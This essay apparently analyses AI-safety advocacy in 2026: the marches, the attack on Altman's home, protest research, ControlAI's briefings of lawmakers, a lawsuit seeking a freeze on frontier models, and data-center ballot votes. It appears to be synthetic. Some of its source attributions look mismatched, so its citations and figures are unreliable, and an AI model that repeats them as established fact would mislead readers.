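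In July about 350 people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rote Fahne News' *San Francisco* called it the largest American demonstration yet against AI development. On 14 November, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI to demand a treaty with China banning superintelligence, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026). The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities for that weekend.

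London's marches have grown. A PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that about 300 came at the peak of a protest in February 2026, or 500 over the whole day by an organiser's count. Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that hundreds marched again in November.

The November protest in San Francisco drew less than half as many people as the July one, even though Jacob Coxon's resignation had spread alarm online in between. Six groups organised the July march together, which may explain some of the difference. Alarm online doesn't seem to bring many people onto the street unless somebody has already organised them.

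### The case for ordinary members

Transformer's article on "normies", meaning people outside the safety community, blamed the small crowds on habit. For years the field relied on long blog posts, private meetings and donors, partly because its members feared publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. In a survey about two years earlier, 17 prominent safety experts had named insularity among the movement's biggest mistakes. According to the article, industry lobbyists and populists filled the space that advocates left.

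The article recommended starting with what people already worry about, such as jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks. Safety advocates have usually feared that bills addressing these concerns would leave out extinction risk. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for Humans First, replied that people's worry about present harms "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Some activists add that a populist movement against AI will grow with or without safety advocates, so the advocates may as well help shape it.

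The London march in February gave some evidence both for and against broad coalitions. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, whose founders include a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The partnership drew a much bigger crowd than PauseAI had drawn alone. But many marchers came because they thought AI was frivolous or bad for the mind, and one musician suggested licensing it for legitimate uses only. People who think AI is useless would probably want very different laws from people who think it will soon overpower everyone.

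### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reported that he had written online about extinction from AI and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years.

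PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many social media users outside the safety movement cheered the attacker on.

Transformer suggested that the movement had made such an attack more likely by raising the alarm before it had built a coalition that could turn fear into political action. That is plausible but hard to test with one case, and a bigger movement would also include more people who might turn violent. Any open group that tells people they may all die within a few years carries this risk. It can reduce the risk by moderating its chat servers, reporting threats and giving frightened newcomers something useful to do, but it can't eliminate it. Opponents who already call advocates dangerous fanatics could cite a single attack as proof.

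### What research on protest has found

Protests often happen where opinion is already changing, so it's hard to tell whether they cause the change. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing places where it rained on the day of the Tea Party rallies with places where it stayed dry. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held the rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Dry places had bigger rallies and gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 midterms, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively.

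In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards Democrats by about two percentage points in presidential elections. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards Republicans. If that pattern holds for AI, an attack like the one in April hurts AI safety advocates politically even when no organisation approves of it.

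Both studies are careful, though rain is an imperfect tool because it can affect a place in ways unrelated to protest. They provide little evidence about the effect of a crowd of 150. Several hundred thousand people attended the Tea Party rallies, about a thousand times as many as attended the largest American protest against AI development.

They also found that protest worked by strengthening one party. The Tea Party moved Republicans to the right, and the civil rights marches won votes for Democrats. Advocates who want votes from both parties therefore have reason to be cautious, since a successful mass movement might firmly commit the Democratic Party to their cause without winning over any Republican senators.

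The nuclear freeze campaign, which Irreplaceable has taken as a model, was better at winning support across party lines. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states where they were on the ballot. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983, but the arms race continued. Some historians credit the movement with making Reagan more willing to negotiate later.

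### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI uses a much cheaper method. Its staff request meetings with lawmakers, explain the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and ask them to support a short public statement. The British version calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staffers and MPs who saw it early on warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

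By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed on to ControlAI's campaign, 93 in the two chambers at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff recruited them in 16 months, starting with no contacts. Of the lawmakers who did not already support the cause when they came to a meeting, nearly half signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza's comparison with eight other British campaigns, gives these figures and ranks ControlAI among the fastest. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the comparison, and they disclose this.

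The ranking depends on who is counted. ControlAI's total includes peers, who don't face elections, and members of legislatures that don't control national AI policy. ControlAI compares less favorably if only MPs are counted.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs a month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 47 | 16 | 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
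| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

*The Big Ask asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, a smaller commitment than ControlAI's statement.*

ControlAI still did well, given that the other three campaigns dealt with subjects MPs already knew. García Martínez, who gave most of the briefings, recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues and the work became easier. She noticed little difference between the parties. A lawmaker's background, such as a degree in computer science or a child working in technology, mattered more.

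ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates directly produced five to ten signatures, or at most one per thousand emails. Meetings produced roughly one signature for every two lawmakers who were not already supporters. The emails may also have made meetings easier to get.

### What the British signatures led to

Supporters' signatures have led to action in Parliament. In March 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs, including Conservatives, backed it, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

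On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers, asked prime minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is about three-quarters of the number who had signed ControlAI's milder statement at Westminster by May, so supporters seem fairly willing to back a much stronger demand.

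The UK government refused to back a ban on superintelligent AI and was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law and often serve to pressure ministers, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Burnham did change his tone on 30 November, when he told MPs that AI was at a tipping point and that humans must always control it. He wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. But he attributed his alarm to advice from the government's own AI Security Institute that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic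 and Google DeepMind over the weekend, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

ControlAI had briefed staff in his office, either under him or under an earlier prime minister, and a hundred supportive lawmakers must have made his speech politically easier. It's hard to give the campaign more credit than that, because events and official experts probably had more influence and the industry had far better access to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry, and about one with ControlAI.

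### The same method in Congress

American lawmakers are harder to reach than Canadian ones. In about nine months, ControlAI's 1.2 full-time-equivalent staff briefed 18 members of Congress, about 1.7 per person per month, and aides in more than 90 offices. ControlAI's only representative in Canada has briefed more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025, about eight a month, and more than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support the campaign (Ishual 2026, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*).

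Suppose half the Republican senators whom advocates brief would sign a statement, as in Britain, and one signer in four would then vote to end debate on an audit bill. Getting the four Republican votes would take 16 signers and 32 briefings, out of 44 Republican senators. Three lobbyists, each giving 1.7 briefings a month, could finish in a little over six months. But if only one signer in eight would cast that vote, advocates would need 64 briefings, more than the number of Republican senators. The share of signers who would vote to end debate matters more than the share of briefed senators who would sign, and British experience doesn't help estimate it, because British signers have not had to defy a leader who calls the danger a hoax.

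Events can make lawmakers much easier to reach for a while. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to struggle to get their attention. In September 2026 he had a meeting planned with one representative, and about six came through the room asking how much time was left and what they could do. It seemed to him that they were asking these questions for the first time, according to an Intelligencer interview quoted by thezvi. The institute benefited from the sudden interest because it already had people and explanations ready.

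Briefings also reach Republicans who are unlikely to attend a protest. At one private session, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the invited experts whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Advocates don't control which other experts attend these sessions, and one answered Crane that AI wasn't going to kill anyone, according to Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI*.

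### Suing to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* named the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an immediate court order barring each company from developing or deploying any model more capable than its current best, according to Athrappully (2026), *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

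The Alliance's chief executive had thought the Sanders ban went too far, but his group is now asking a judge for a freeze.

The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws or policies. They argue that the labs create a public nuisance and defy the state's policy of developing frontier AI safely, and that the labs' agents break into computers. As evidence, they quote the labs' warnings, including a statement by Anthropic to financial regulators that a catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. They also cite a California law that stops a developer from escaping liability by blaming the AI's autonomy.

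The plaintiffs must first show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff and resources to fight the practice it complains about, and the four groups say they have done so.

They must then persuade a judge to decide a question that Congress and the president have left open. California courts can decline cases under this law that would require them to set complex economic policy. OpenAI made a related argument against an earlier lawsuit in Hawaii, calling the regulation of AI a "political question", according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. A freeze on five American companies would also face the objection about China that Republicans make to any moratorium. The court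 is therefore unlikely to grant the full order, but if the case survives the first motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal safety documents that no regulator has published.

State attorneys general are better placed because their states have given them power to enforce consumer law. Florida's James Uthmeier, a Republican, sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The company had other reasons to pause after that summer's break-ins, so the lawsuit doesn't fully explain the decision. In October eight more states sued, seeking to ban OpenAI from developing self-improving models that it couldn't show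 to be aligned with human values.

Republicans have acted more readily in court than in Congress. They can sue one company over a specific harm without contradicting the president on whether AI could end the world.

### Data centers on the ballot

Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures in November 2026, according to Gage's count. The measures were spread over ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts about 45 measures, of which 33 restrictive ones passed. The two counts probably differ because they include different measures. On either count, the industry lost most of the measures, including some in conservative places.

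These votes were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. A resident who opposes a server campus next door is voting on land and costs, as Landes argues, and may have no opinion on superintelligence. The votes also don't restrict AI development much. The United States has about 3,100 counties and some 19,000 towns and cities, so a company that loses in one can usually try another.

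In about half the states, advocates could propose a law themselves and put it to a statewide vote. A vote on independent audits would bypass a hostile legislature, and polls suggest the proposal would start with a large lead. But money matters more in ballot campaigns than in most elections. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200m on a successful California measure that exempted their drivers from a state labour law. A defeat on audits would also give cautious legislators an excuse not to act.

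### Whether pressure makes politicians act

Public alarm clearly prompts politicians to make statements and proposals. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that in the week after Coxon resigned, dozens of members of both parties promoted AI bills and House Democrats considered a select committee. It also reported that Josh Hawley told Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. A spectator at a Senate hearing that autumn, whose account thezvi reproduced, was surprised that senators understood terms such as misalignment. One senator asked whether Congress should simply make recursive self-improvement illegal.

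Three weeks of intense attention produced the Accord, some hearings and several investigations, but no statute. To produce a law, pressure needs a bill with a finished text, sponsors and a place on the calendar. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that lobbyists and staff thought the only viable bill before 2027 was the unfinished draft that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating.

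A bill can also include harmful provisions. ethanelasky heard from people involved in drafting that some versions would license only for-profit auditors, or bar auditors from taking money from funders connected to the labs. Such conditions could exclude METR and Apollo Research, two of the most experienced nonprofit testers. Protests are unlikely to address details like these, so changing them depends on people who read the drafts and know whom to call.

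The new Congress makes it easier to pass AI safety measures. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might already have large majorities, and that Democrats can attach measures to must-pass bills. Public pressure would help these proposals more than it would help a ban that Trump would veto.

Other causes may draw public pressure away from AI safety. Leicht told ChinaTalk before the midterms that worries about jobs, data centers and rogue models might merge into one big story about AI, or might stay apart and "die three separate deaths". So far they look separate. On 9 November police arrested five people who were blocking an entrance to Anthropic's New York offices. They had come with climate and community groups that feared a financial crash from Anthropic's share sale, according to Tom's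 Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A politician could satisfy these protesters, and voters worried about data centers, without doing anything about loss of control.

Protest carries a real risk of polarization, and other tactics outside elections carry a smaller one. The main American marches have been in San Francisco, which leans Democratic, and several of the groups involved come from the left. Private briefings give party leaders nothing to react to, and lawsuits by Republican attorneys general don't follow the usual party division. Bannon and Sanders drew support from both sides at the Pro-Human Assembly, but few right-wing groups have yet organised their own marches against superintelligence.

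On this evidence, a donor who wants a law by 2028 should fund people to brief legislators before funding marches. Three people produced most of ControlAI's British results, and the same three salaries would not noticeably enlarge a protest. Somebody who thinks only a pause would be enough has a better reason to build a mass movement, since a pause seems unlikely without enormous public pressure. But a mass movement takes years to build, and the people most attracted to the idea tend to think little time is left.

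### Signs of failure

A membership group's progress is best judged by its turnout in an ordinary month, when AI isn't in the news. If San Francisco's crowds stay between 150 and 350 through 2027 while polls show growing fear of AI, the organisers are reaching the same few hundred people. Another bad sign would be newspapers mentioning the groups mainly when police arrest somebody.

Briefing campaigns can collect signatures indefinitely without changing a vote. If the Commons votes on the emergency shutdown power or a similar one, ControlAI should publish how many of its British signers voted for it. In Congress, the equivalent measure is how many briefed members sponsor an audit or incident-reporting bill within a year. If Republican offices stop accepting meetings while Democratic offices keep accepting them, the method has lost its main advantage, which is access to both parties.

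If the judge dismisses the lawsuit because the plaintiffs suffered no loss, advocates would be roughly where they started. A ruling that courts should not limit AI development would be worse, because OpenAI could cite it against Florida and the other states.

The test for the data center campaigners is whether they take up other issues after they win. Safety groups that helped them should find out by the summer of 2027 how many have since written to a legislator about something other than a data center.
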